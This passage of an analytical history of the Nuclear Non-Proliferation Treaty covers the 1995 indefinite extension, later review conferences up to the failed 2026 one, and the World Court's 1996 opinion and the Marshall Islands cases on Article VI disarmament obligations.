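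The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted the treaty to become permanent, and on 11 May 1995 it did, without a vote. The non-nuclear states obtained more frequent reviews, a list of disarmament objectives and a resolution on the Middle East.

### The choices under Article X(2)

The conference could continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it "for an additional fixed period or periods", but it could not end the treaty at once. Most of the argument was about the word "periods", because the article contained no rule for what should happen when one period ended and the next was due to begin.

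South Africa's government lawyers examined the options for extending the treaty in an opinion that South Africa presented at a preparatory meeting in January 1995. They concluded that the treaty would end automatically after a single fixed period. Successive periods would require a vote at the end of each one, either to end the treaty or to continue it. The lawyers thought a vote to continue was more consistent with Article X(2), and diplomats came to call this South Africa's "third option". *Birth of a norm champion* (Onderco and Van Wyk, 2019) reconstructs the episode from archives and interviews.

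| Form of extension | Supporters | What happens when a period ends | What non-nuclear states could still threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite | The United States, Russia and their allies | Periods no longer apply | Withdrawal, one state at a time |
| One fixed period | Nigeria, at first | The treaty expires | To refuse a replacement treaty |
| Successive periods, unless a majority objects | Indonesia and its partners | The treaty continues unless a majority of the parties votes to stop it | To end the treaty, if they can form a majority |
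| Successive periods, each needing approval | South Africa's diplomats, privately | The treaty expires unless a majority of the parties votes to continue it | To withhold their votes |

With successive periods, it matters a great deal which side needs a majority. If a majority is required to stop the treaty, critics of the nuclear powers must unite more than half the parties against a treaty that most of them value. Malaysia, which backed this version with 25-year periods, admitted that it would "in effect" have made the treaty indefinite. The nuclear powers must find the majority themselves if one is required to continue the treaty, and every abstention or absence counts against them. Absences were a real danger, since only 84 of the 140 parties had attended the 1990 review conference.

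*Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005), which the conference's president, Dhanapala, wrote with a UN colleague, says he personally preferred 25-year periods that would renew automatically unless a majority objected. He reasoned that even a small chance of losing the treaty would give the nuclear powers a motive to disarm, and many non-nuclear governments agreed.

### The campaign before the conference

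The United States began campaigning for permanence well before the conference. Onderco and Van Wyk mention that it formally approached some seventy countries besides South Africa. Washington and its allies also encouraged more states to join the treaty and attend, since absent parties would make it harder to reach a majority.

The nuclear powers made some concessions before the vote. The United States, which had already decided to stop testing and negotiate a test ban, dropped its demand for a clause that would let states leave such a ban after ten years. Britain and France gave up their claim to a right to test in exceptional circumstances. On 11 April, six days before the conference opened, the Security Council passed resolution 984, on security assurances for states that had renounced nuclear weapons. Dhanapala and Rydell consider the shift on testing crucial but see little movement on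 anything else, and call the approach a "lowest cost strategy". The approaching vote probably explains some of the timing. It explains the change in testing policy less well, since the Cold War was over and the major nuclear powers had already gathered a great deal of test data.

Over a hundred members of the Non-Aligned Movement were parties to the treaty, and Thomas Graham, who led the American effort, later wrote that no option could have prevailed against the movement's coordinated opposition. But its members never coordinated, because they disagreed about how long the extension should last and what conditions to attach. While they argued, other governments were winning them over individually. In January German diplomats could identify only 50 or 60 certain votes for indefinite extension, with 25 to 35 more states leaning that way. On 6 April they counted 101 states firmly committed and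 12 leaning.

The two sides also fought over whether to vote in secret, and never settled the question. The Non-Aligned states wanted a secret ballot to protect their members from pressure, while the Western and Eastern groups wanted an open one. Dhanapala noticed that even some states ready to support permanence asked for secrecy, which he took as a sign that the majority was somewhat fragile. The parties did agree to an Indonesian plan to vote on all proposals at once, dropping the least popular if none reached a majority. This prevented a quick vote on permanence alone in the first week.

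### South Africa's change of position

South Africa had dismantled six nuclear devices, joined the treaty in 1991 and held its first democratic election in 1994. Both sides wanted its support. Its diplomats planned to offer the third option, with fifteen-year periods, as a compromise. They expected most countries to ask for five-year periods and the United States to refuse anything under twenty-five years.

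Peter Goosen, the foreign ministry's leading official on nuclear matters, advised keeping this plan quiet. When American diplomats asked, South African officials said they favoured extending the treaty "perpetually". They meant successive periods with a vote at each changeover, but a listener could easily take the word to mean an indefinite extension.

Meanwhile, American leaders approached the politicians above him. President Bill Clinton and the retired general Colin Powell wrote to Nelson Mandela in February. Around the start of March, Clinton told the deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, in Washington that permanent renewal was his top foreign policy priority, according to someone who attended the meeting. The message does not seem to have reached the rest of the government. At the end of March, the foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, still said in Cairo that he preferred a limited extension.

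On 1 April officials presented the options to Mbeki at a government guest house in Pretoria. Jean du Preez, the ministry's desk officer for the treaty, took part in the meeting and describes it in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2026). Nzo wanted a limited extension, and his adviser wanted a single fixed period, in line with other Non-Aligned states. Mbeki overruled both. He argued that freedom from nuclear annihilation was comparable to a basic human right, and that the treaty was too important to put at risk. He proposed that South Africa support permanence and ask the parties to adopt disarmament principles alongside it. Goosen and du Preez drafted the principles overnight.

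Du Preez denies that American pressure decided the matter and says that later conversations with officials on both sides turned up no evidence of it. Onderco and Van Wyk, who could not interview Mbeki, are less sure. They think he weighed both relations with Washington and his government's commitment to human rights. Both considerations favoured making the treaty permanent, so the evidence cannot show which mattered more.

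According to the record of the Pretoria meeting, the proposal for principles "was not a condition" of South Africa's support for indefinite extension. Nzo announced that support at the conference on 19 April, before anyone had agreed to the principles, and called any arrangement that might end the treaty unacceptable. He suggested using the principles as a "yardstick" for judging what each party had done. The idea appealed to delegates from every group, and Dhanapala asked the South Africans to turn it into a draft.

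### Three proposals and no vote

Non-Aligned ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, from 25 to 27 April, during the second week of the conference. Indonesia hoped they would jointly support 25-year periods. South Africa and Benin opposed this, and the meeting ended without agreement.

Delegations had until the evening of 5 May to submit proposals, and the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) lists three. Canada proposed a simple indefinite extension on behalf of 103 states, and eight more joined later, bringing the total to 111. Indonesia and ten other states proposed extending the treaty for successive 25-year periods, and three more joined them, bringing the total to 14. Mexico alone proposed an indefinite extension with disarmament measures, including a call on the nuclear powers to stop producing nuclear weapons.

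If all its sponsors voted for it, Canada's proposal would win with 21 votes to spare. Dhanapala was not certain they would. Mexico's text appealed to many of them because it combined permanence with disarmament commitments. He also thought a divided vote would damage confidence in the treaty, even if the majority was legally sufficient. On 8 May he postponed the decision for 48 hours and tried to finish a package on which no country would demand a vote.

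Dhanapala had been negotiating the package of documents with about 25 delegations, including all five nuclear powers. South Africa supplied the first draft of the principles. Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, arrived from Bandung wanting explicit links between the documents, and his delegation added specific disarmament goals. Dhanapala's draft of the extension decision originally began "Decides, by consensus". Some states refused to say they agreed with permanence but could accept that most parties wanted it. The final wording therefore says the treaty shall continue indefinitely "as a majority exists" for that outcome.

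The Arab states nearly upset the arrangement. Israel had unsafeguarded nuclear facilities and had not joined the treaty, and on 9 May fourteen Arab governments submitted a resolution calling on it to join without delay. American and Egyptian diplomats had been negotiating separately over the issue. A compromise resolution, sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia, called on all states in the Middle East to join and endorsed a zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, but it lacked the direct appeal to Israel that Jordan and others wanted. It reached delegations in English only on the morning of 11 May, and the conference waived its 24-hour rule so it could act that day.

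At the meeting that day, Dhanapala first asked whether anyone objected to adopting the three decisions without a vote, and no one did. The conference then adopted the Middle East resolution in the same way. Critics of the extension spoke immediately afterwards. Malaysia said that it did not have the conference's consensus and that a secret ballot would have come out differently. Nigeria said it could not support it. Egypt and Syria refused to endorse a permanent obligation for themselves while Israel had none. Any of these countries could have objected a few minutes earlier and forced the conference to decide how to vote, but they presumably expected to lose in public.

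### What the non-nuclear states obtained

The first decision strengthened the reviews. The parties would hold preparatory meetings in each of the three years before a review conference, so they would meet in four years out of every five. They would discuss substance at the preparatory meetings as well as procedure.

The second decision, "Principles and Objectives for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament", listed what the reviews should measure. It named a test ban and a treaty to stop the production of fissile material for weapons. The superpowers had struck specific measures of this kind out of Mexico's draft of Article VI in 1967, so getting them into an agreed text was a gain. The gain was limited because the first two decisions were, in Dhanapala's words, "politically binding", whereas the extension binds the parties in law.

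| Promise in 1995 | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent preparatory meetings | From 1997 | Kept |
| Finish negotiating a test ban | 1996 | Kept, but the treaty has never entered into force |
| Negotiate an end to fissile material production for weapons | "Immediate" start | Broken; governments have still not negotiated a text |
| "Systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons | None | Partly kept; the United States and Russia made large cuts, and all five powers still have arsenals |
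| Consider further security assurances | None | No general treaty followed |
| Bring every state into the treaty | None | Brazil and Cuba joined; India, Israel and Pakistan did not |
| More nuclear-free zones | 2000, as a hope | African and Southeast Asian states signed treaties by 1996 |
| Stronger inspections in non-nuclear states | None | Kept; the IAEA approved a tougher model agreement in 1997 |
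| Nuclear supplies only for states that accept full safeguards | None | Many suppliers ignored it after the United States sought an opening for India in 2005 |
| A Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | None | Not achieved |

The promises that fared best either concerned procedure or matched what the nuclear powers already wanted. Stronger inspections, for example, placed a further obligation on non-nuclear states. The test ban is the best evidence of a concession, but Japan's delegate warned on 11 May that any nuclear test would undermine the significance of the extension, and China and France both tested shortly afterwards.

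A weakness of the Middle East resolution was that it sought to change the conduct of Israel, which had promised nothing. But it gave Arab governments a lasting basis for demanding action from its three sponsors. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, judge that the conference had to deal with the Middle East issue to extend the treaty without a vote.

### A negotiated exchange or an American victory?

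Dhanapala says the parties accepted permanence in exchange for accountability from the nuclear powers. Kimball and Rydell likewise call the outcome a "package deal". Iran's delegate went further on the day of the decision, calling it a "conditional indefinite extension". Scholars who emphasise American power after the Cold War regard the package as a way for the losers to save face. In their view, the United States no longer had to worry about driving Non-Aligned states towards Moscow, so it could press them one by one, and it gave them promises that nobody could enforce.

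The order of events supports the second account, at least on the length of the extension. German diplomats counted 101 firm supporters before Nzo had presented any principles, and South Africa's support did not depend on them. The text of the extension decision does not support Iran's description either. Its preamble mentions the other two decisions, but it does not provide for the treaty to lapse if the nuclear powers break their promises.

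Westdal acknowledged the pressure in an interview after the conference and said that powerful countries often behave this way over important issues. Mexico, which had long led the demand for disarmament, had needed an American-led financial rescue that winter, and Dhanapala found its normally forceful ambassador "unusually subdued". Venezuela's ambassador left during the conference, reportedly because he disagreed with his government's policy.

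It is less clear that most states were reluctant. Du Preez doubts Canada's numbers. He says many Non-Aligned delegates told the South Africans they had signed without instructions from their capitals. He also cites a survey by two advocacy groups that found only 63 to 73 delegations in favour of unconditional, indefinite extension and about 92 undecided or in favour of something else. That survey relied on public statements and combined undecided states with opponents. In the 116 opening speeches, the Acronym Institute counted 35 states that wanted an unconditional, indefinite extension and 44 that wanted an indefinite one without saying whether it should have conditions. Only three opposed indefinite extension outright. Much of the disagreement was therefore about conditions rather than duration.

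Many non-nuclear states also wanted permanence for their own reasons. Canada organised the majority in favour, and France, speaking for the European Union, called the extension a priority for all EU members. These included Germany and Italy, which had fought hardest against a permanent treaty in 1967. Both were protected by American nuclear weapons and had an interest in keeping their neighbours without nuclear weapons, so it would be odd to describe them as having been manoeuvred into supporting the extension.

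On the fairest reading, the United States got the permanent extension it wanted and accepted the package to avoid a vote. Onderco and Van Wyk conclude that the extension would probably have passed even against South African opposition, but after a bitter fight that left the parties divided. By the last week, the critics could no longer prevent permanent extension, but they could still force the nuclear powers to win it by an open and contested majority, which would have weakened the treaty's claim to universal support. The nuclear powers conceded little to avoid that. Malaysia complained that, "seemingly confident of numbers", they had rejected nearly all the deadlines that it and others had proposed.

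### Could the non-nuclear states have refused?

Refusing to extend the treaty at all would have harmed the states that refused, because they would have lost their neighbours' promises not to build the bomb and the inspections that checked those promises. The danger was clear in 1995, as inspectors had recently uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme and North Korea had threatened to leave the treaty. In the earlier 1968 bargaining example, a small state was better off by 5 inside the treaty, so its threat to let the treaty collapse would not be believable.

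A state could carry out a threat to refuse permanence without harming itself, because it could vote to extend the treaty for another 25 years and keep all of it in the meantime. The critics also did not have to persuade the nuclear powers, since 90 votes would have been enough to decide the extension.

This was hard because each state would face the consequences of refusing alone, while all of them would share the benefit. Suppose that keeping a limited term is worth 4 to a government, that it would lose 1 in aid or goodwill by openly opposing the United States, and that its own vote has a one-in-ten chance of deciding the outcome. Its expected gain from opposing permanence is 0.4, less than the 1 it would lose, so it signs Canada's list, even though every such government would prefer that enough of them held out. With a secret ballot it would lose nothing by opposing permanence, so it would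 do so. That is presumably why the Non-Aligned states fought so long for one. It is uncertain whether a secret ballot would have changed the result, since 22 of Canada's 111 sponsors would have had to vote differently.

A deadlock might not have helped the critics either. Graham had argued since 1989 that if the conference failed to agree, the treaty would stay in force until the parties decided otherwise. Other governments could dispute this reading of Article X(2), but a state that expected the United States to act on it had little reason to risk a quarrel.

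The value of a limited term also depends on how the next decision would have gone. A 25-year extension would have expired in 2020, and the review conference due that year did not meet until 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Du Preez, who had helped to draft the third option, thinks the parties might have been unable to agree on a further period. Under the third option, that failure would have ended the treaty for everyone. Under Indonesia's proposal, the treaty would have continued, because its critics would have needed a majority of all the parties to stop it.

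## Review conferences and court cases since 1975

Non-nuclear states in the NPT had two ways to hold the nuclear powers to Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause. They could judge the powers' record at a review conference, which the parties have held roughly every five years since 1975, or they could ask a court what the article requires. They won some strong statements of the obligation, but no means of enforcing it. Both methods mattered more after 1995, because the parties would never again vote on whether to renew the treaty.

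### How a review conference works

British officials had promised in 1967 that a review would let non-nuclear states "hold a pistol" to the nuclear ones, but Harries notes that there was no obvious way to carry out the threat. Alva Myrdal of Sweden asked what would follow an unsatisfactory verdict from a review. Sweden proposed a right to leave the treaty if disarmament stalled, which the nuclear powers refused. The non-nuclear states did widen the review to cover the purposes of the treaty's preamble, which deals with disarmament more fully than the articles do. This guaranteed that disarmament would come up, but a dissatisfied state could do little except refuse to agree to the final document.

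A review conference lasts about four weeks. Delegations debate how the treaty is working, and the president summarizes the debate in a draft, with brackets around passages still in dispute. The parties can vote but by custom do not, so one state can block a text that all the others support. On the last day the president can formally table the draft, which forces any objector to object in public. This puts pressure only on states that would find it embarrassing. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy 2026), an account of the latest conference's final day, calls tabling the draft one of the president's most formidable levers.

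Even a document that everyone accepts is only a political commitment. It does not amend the treaty, and a government that ignores it faces complaints at the next conference.

If a non-nuclear state breaks its obligations, IAEA inspectors can find the breach and the agency's 35-nation board can report it to the UN Security Council. Article VI has no equivalent inspectors or board. The Straits Times' *What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* reports that in September 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed that the board report Iran to the Council. The five nuclear-weapon states are the Council's permanent members, and each has a veto.

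The early conferences showed that criticism had few consequences for the nuclear powers. In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union cited their first agreements limiting strategic weapons as progress. The other parties welcomed the agreements but declared their "serious concern" that the arms race had continued unabated. In 1980 and 1990 disagreements over Article VI, particularly over a test ban in 1990, prevented any final declaration. *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the treaty, describes how the 1985 conference avoided this outcome. Non-aligned and neutral states had drafted two resolutions, one for a moratorium on nuclear tests and one for a freeze on arsenals. They agreed not to put them to a vote, and the conference printed them in its final document, outside the agreed declaration. A vote would have shown how many states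 wanted a freeze, but it would have ended the consensus and left the nuclear powers free to ignore the result.

PassBlue's *Will the NPT Review End Successfully?* (2026) reports that six of the ten conferences before 2026 ended without a consensus document. Those six must include the 1995 conference, where the parties made the treaty permanent but could not agree on a review of how it was working. Reaching Critical Will counts that conference as a success.

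### The thirteen steps and the 64-point plan

The non-nuclear states did best at the 2000 review conference. In 1998, just after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, eight governments had formed the New Agenda Coalition to press for disarmament. Slovenia had left by 2000, but the other seven members, Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden, took part in the conference. They came from several regions and political groups, so the nuclear powers could not dismiss them as one bloc repeating its usual position.

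The five nuclear-weapon states opened the conference by declaring their commitment to the "ultimate goals" of eliminating nuclear weapons and of general disarmament. The coalition wanted to drop the word "ultimate", since a government can hold an ultimate goal for ever without achieving it. It asked the five to undertake to eliminate their nuclear arsenals and to hold accelerated negotiations between 2000 and 2005. After closed talks with the coalition, the five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals but would not accept the five-year period. The undertaking became one of thirteen "practical steps" towards implementing Article VI.

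The five nuclear powers had reasons to want an agreement that year. It was the first review since the treaty became permanent, and a failure would have suggested that they had stopped listening to other states once they had the permanent treaty they wanted. The United States was also facing criticism for its missile defence plans and the Senate's rejection of the test ban.

| Step agreed in 2000 | Position in 2026 |
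|---|---|
| 1. Bring the test-ban treaty into force | Not in force |
| 2. Hold no test explosions in the meantime | Kept, although the United States accuses China of a test in 2020 |
| 3. Negotiate an end to fissile material production for weapons within five years | Negotiations never began |
| 4. Create a body on nuclear disarmament in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva | Partly kept; discussion groups met from 2018, without negotiations |
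| 5. Make reductions irreversible | Not kept; France announced in 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal |
| 6. Undertake to eliminate all arsenals | All five powers still have them |
| 7. Carry out the START II cuts, agree on START III and preserve the treaty limiting missile defences | START II and the missile-defence treaty collapsed in 2002 |
| 8. Have the IAEA verify surplus American and Russian weapons material | The parties stopped work in 2002 |
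| 9. Make further cuts, disclose more, lower alert levels and reduce the role of nuclear weapons | Partly kept; several arsenals shrank, but some are growing again |
| 10. Dispose of surplus fissile material under international checks | Partly kept; Russia turned bomb uranium into reactor fuel, but a plutonium agreement failed |
| 11. Reaffirm general disarmament as the final objective | Required only words |
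| 12. Report regularly on Article VI | Partly kept; the five adopted a common format in 2014 |
| 13. Develop ways of verifying disarmament | Kept; research continues |

By this count, governments have kept two of the thirteen steps, partly kept four and failed to keep six. The remaining step required only a statement. A reader who gave more credit for the large cuts of the 2000s might count step 9 as kept, but the pattern would be much the same. The two steps counted as kept here are a promise not to test, which the five nuclear powers made after they had stopped testing, and research on verification, which does not commit anyone to dismantle a warhead.

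The steps lost much of their force within a few years. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Russia responded by abandoning START II. At the 2005 conference the administration of George W. Bush no longer accepted all thirteen steps, though the previous administration had agreed to them, and the other parties had no remedy. Delegations spent much of the conference arguing about whether the agenda could refer to earlier commitments, and they adopted no substantive document.

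President Barack Obama's support for a world without nuclear weapons made the next conference much friendlier. In 2010 the parties adopted a 64-point action plan, whose first 22 points concerned disarmament. Elbahtimy recalls spontaneous applause in the hall. An early draft called for the nuclear powers to begin consultations by 2011 and for the UN Secretary-General to call a conference in 2014 on a timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons. Delegates replaced this with a request that the five speed up their efforts and report back in 2014. The five did report back, and Russia and the United States brought New START, a treaty limiting their long-range weapons, into force in 2011, as the plan asked, but the two had signed it before the conference opened.

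Much of the rest repeated promises from 1995 and 2000. Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a joint statement by non-governmental groups, says that the five have not met all the disarmament goals they accepted in 1995, 2000 and 2010, and that they are not negotiating disarmament with one another. The statement is advocacy, but the table is consistent with it.

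Non-nuclear states have not always pressed hard for these promises to be kept. The Arms Control Association's *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* describes most delegations as reluctant to dwell on the 2010 plan. It puts much of the blame for this "collective amnesia" on the nuclear powers, but also criticises the many non-nuclear states that deferred to them.

### Three failures in a row

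The next three conferences failed because of disputes over particular regions or countries. In 2010 the parties had called for a 2012 conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, but it never took place. The 2015 draft would have set a new deadline of March 2016. The United States, supported by Britain and Canada, blocked the document because of this proposal. Israel, which is outside the treaty, also opposed the plan and got the result it wanted through its allies.

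The pandemic delayed the next conference until August 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia alone rejected the final text. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

The main dispute in 2026 was over Iran. The last draft contained a bracketed paragraph saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on criticism of Iran. Iran refused to be singled out and wanted the conference to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites, as an earlier draft had. The American delegate said his government would have joined a consensus on the last draft and accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage.

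It is hard to blame either country alone, partly because the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never tabled the text. He said he wanted to remain neutral and that the parties had difficulties with more than one section. Tabling the American wording would have made any Iranian objection public, and tabling a version without it would have done the same for any American objection. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026) reports that some delegations thanked him for not deepening their divisions. But his decision also spared the objectors the embarrassment that discourages states from blocking a document.

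Drawing on the three failures, Mark Goodman argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even though they cannot ignore them. But Arab governments regard action on the Middle East as part of the bargain that made the treaty permanent, and are unlikely to agree to discuss it elsewhere. Removing one dispute might not have saved the 2026 conference either. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls Iran the primary cause of its failure but notes that other disputes, including one over North Korea, could have produced the same result.

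In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), Ankit Panda, one of the five contributors, instead blames the treaty's longer-term fragmentation on growing discord among the nuclear-weapon states, chiefly Russia, the United States and China. His explanation fits 2022 well but 2015 less well. It also leaves out that the nuclear powers could still cooperate when the subject was their own obligations.

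### What the nuclear powers removed in 2026

The draft document shrank from 13 pages to eight. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove commitments to specific action on disarmament. Kimball adds that they removed every passage that would have committed them to begin "negotiations on disarmament", or even to hold urgent discussions. Elbahtimy and Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, each compare the drafts and show many of the changes. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) is openly angry, but its details largely match calmer observers' accounts.

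| Subject | Earlier in the conference | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 | "Reaffirmed" | "Recalled" |
| Arms control talks | A direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START | "Constructive dialogue" that could help future discussions |
| Reports by the nuclear powers | Interactive plenary sessions in every review cycle | A "private plenary", in the next cycle only |
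| Humanitarian harm | Consequences of any use of nuclear weapons | Consequences of nuclear war |
| Nuclear weapons on allies' soil | A cautious note that discussion continued | No mention |
| Promises not to use nuclear weapons first | A reference | No mention |
| North Korea | A call for a Korean peninsula without nuclear weapons | No mention |

According to Rauf, Russia pressed for the narrower wording on humanitarian harm. It also wanted to replace "total elimination" of nuclear weapons with "ultimate and complete elimination", which would have restored "ultimate", the word the New Agenda Coalition had fought to remove in 2000. The president dropped other passages himself because he thought states could not agree on them. Elbahtimy writes that many non-nuclear states nonetheless attributed the deletions to heavy lobbying by nuclear-armed states.

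The non-nuclear majority did win one argument, though only partly. The United States tried to remove support for the test-ban treaty, but most other parties insisted on keeping it. The final draft still stressed the need for nuclear-weapon states to ratify the treaty and maintain their moratoriums on testing. However, Rauf says the drafters deleted a separate sentence recognising a norm against testing.

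The reporting sessions were the most practical item left. Non-nuclear states had wanted for years to question the nuclear powers about their national reports, and even the weakened text provided for a structured discussion. When the main document failed, the United States proposed adopting this part separately. China objected to picking out one part of the package, and Russia and Iran also opposed it. The proposal failed because, like the main document, it needed consensus.

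The Netherlands and several partners also proposed holding two preparatory meetings instead of three and bringing the next conference forward to 2030. They said this would be more efficient. Rauf suspects they wanted to relieve the pressure on NATO governments, though he offers no direct evidence. The change would have reduced the opportunities for questioning that the parties had agreed on in 1995. This proposal failed too, and the next conference will meet in 2031.

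The non-nuclear states might have gained little even if the conference had succeeded. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* says a large majority of them were ready to adopt a document that largely watered down their priorities. The New Agenda Coalition complained afterwards that non-nuclear states had shown considerable flexibility and the nuclear powers too little. That flexibility was probably part of the problem, since the nuclear powers had little reason to offer more if the other side would accept less.

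Some commentators argued before the conference that the treaty could work without an agreed document, since its legal obligations and inspections would continue. Elbahtimy rejects this as "self-soothing" because a treaty also depends on its parties accepting its authority. In October, the Arms Control Association's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) called the review process the best mechanism for dealing with problems such as nuclear buildups, but warned that the process was becoming irrelevant. In late November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

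The greater danger for non-nuclear states is that nuclear powers will stop treating disarmament as part of the agreement. Rauf reports that at the end of the conference the American delegate said, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty." Canada, a close ally, called on the nuclear powers to "honour their word". *A Broken Bargain?*, from BASIC, a British think tank on nuclear policy, argues that governments increasingly interpret the treaty's obligations as separate from one another. If a nuclear power thinks its duty to disarm is separate from other states' duty not to acquire nuclear weapons, it has no reason to worry that a bad review will harm non-proliferation.

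### Why threats to leave have not worked

A non-nuclear state could threaten to leave the treaty over slow disarmament, but none has left for that reason. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 during a confrontation with the United States over its nuclear programme, and it went on to build and test weapons. The Iranian lawmakers who proposed leaving in 2026 complained mainly that membership had not protected their country from attack.

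Withdrawing from the treaty over slow disarmament would be legally awkward. Article X requires "extraordinary events" that endanger a state's supreme interests, and slow disarmament has been normal for more than fifty years. The nuclear powers had also refused to name it as a ground for withdrawal. A determined government could still claim that the article covers its case, since each state judges its own supreme interests.

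The practical obstacles to leaving the treaty are larger. A state that left would free itself from its promise not to build a bomb, and its neighbours would wonder why. Suppliers might cut off nuclear fuel and equipment, and the Security Council might take up the matter. If enough others followed, the state would also lose the assurance that its neighbours would not acquire nuclear weapons. Brazil or Mexico would be taking these risks to punish the United States or Russia, which already have large arsenals and would suffer less from the treaty's collapse than many of the states leaving it.

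States that sincerely want disarmament have the weakest reason to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A threat to withdraw is therefore most believable from a state that may want a bomb, which makes that state a poor advocate for disarmament. Harries considers mass withdrawal over disarmament "essentially out of the question" on political and legal grounds.

He considers a boycott of the review process more conceivable. Egypt tried a small version in 2013, when it walked out of a preparatory meeting in Geneva because the expected conference on the Middle East had not been held. The other parties continued without it, and Egypt returned for later meetings. A larger boycott would damage the appearance of worldwide support for the treaty, but the absent states would give up their main opportunity to question the nuclear powers.

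Nuclear powers can still misjudge how much frustration non-nuclear states will tolerate. Harries warned in 2015 that calling the bluff of these states might create political momentum that damaged the NPT, even though most governments benefited from it. Two years later, many non-nuclear states backed a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. They also stayed in the NPT, which suggests he was right both about their frustration and about why they would not leave.

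### The World Court's opinion of 1996

Courts offered a way around the consensus rule, since judges can decide a question without the nuclear powers' agreement. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly, with support from many non-aligned states, asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court hears legal disputes between states and also gives advisory opinions to UN bodies. No state could veto the Assembly's request, but the Court's opinion would not bind anyone.

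The Court answered on 8 July 1996. Its fourteen judges agreed on several points:

- International law contains no specific authorisation to threaten or use nuclear weapons.
- Any threat or use that breaks the UN Charter's rules on force is unlawful.
- Any use must comply with the law of armed conflict, including the rules protecting civilians.
- States have an obligation to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations.

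The judges could not agree on whether nuclear weapons are always illegal. The Court found, by eleven votes to three, that no treaty or custom banned them comprehensively. It then split seven to seven on its central conclusion, which passed on the casting vote of its president, Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria. The conclusion was that using nuclear weapons would "generally" break the law of armed conflict, but that the Court could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. That exception suited the nuclear powers, which say they keep the weapons for precisely such a case. The tie somewhat overstates support for their position, because three of the seven dissenters thought the Court should have condemned the weapons without exception.

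The unanimous statement about negotiations was a more useful victory for the non-nuclear states. In their draft of January 1968, the superpowers had replaced Mexico's phrase, negotiations "to arrive at" agreements, with negotiations "on" measures, so a government could claim to comply just by talking. The judges restored much of what the non-nuclear states had lost in the drafting by reading the final article as an obligation to achieve nuclear disarmament through negotiations in good faith.

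Critics of this reading have a fair argument. The General Assembly had asked about the use of nuclear weapons, and the judges volunteered their view of Article VI without hearing full argument on it. The negotiating record also shows that the drafters deliberately avoided promising a result, and a single government cannot guarantee that a negotiation among several will succeed. The opinion makes more sense if it requires each state to genuinely aim to finish the talks, not prolong them indefinitely, though even that is a stricter standard than the nuclear powers had accepted.

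After the opinion, the General Assembly began passing a yearly resolution, introduced by Malaysia, that called for negotiations on a convention to eliminate nuclear weapons. The ban treaty's preamble later repeated the Court's sentence about negotiations. Diplomats still use the opinion in arguments over Article VI, and Rauf cited it in 2026 against the American claim about the treaty's name. But the nuclear powers did not open the negotiations the judges had described.

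Protesters tried to use the opinion in national courts. In 1999 three women boarded a floating laboratory connected with Britain's Trident nuclear submarines in a Scottish loch and threw its equipment into the water. A judge in Greenock, Margaret Gimblett, directed the jury to acquit them of malicious damage after they used the opinion to argue that they had acted to prevent a crime under international law. Scotland's High Court examined the legal questions in 2001 and rejected that defence, though the acquittals stood. The submarines remained in service.

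### The Marshall Islands cases

On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands, a small Pacific state, filed claims at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states, seeking a ruling that would bind a nuclear power. The United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests in the islands between 1946 and 1958, and the islanders still lived with the contamination and displacement.

The Marshall Islands argued that the nine nuclear-armed states were improving their arsenals instead of negotiating in good faith towards disarmament. It asked the Court to declare a breach and order each state to start complying within a year, but did not seek compensation for the tests. Its claim against Britain relied on both Article VI of the NPT and custom, the unwritten law that binds states generally. The claims against India and Pakistan relied on custom alone because neither had ever joined the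 NPT.

Most of the cases never began, because the Court can judge a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Of the nine states, only Britain, India and Pakistan had done so in advance. The Marshall Islands invited the other six to accept it for these cases, and none agreed. Those six included the United States and Russia, which have about nine-tenths of the world's nuclear weapons.

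The three remaining governments objected that there was no legal "dispute" for the Court to settle. On 5 October 2016 the judges upheld the objection by nine votes to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases. In the British case they split eight to eight, and the president, Ronny Abraham of France, used his casting vote to uphold it. The Court dismissed all three claims without deciding whether any of the governments had broken the duty to disarm.

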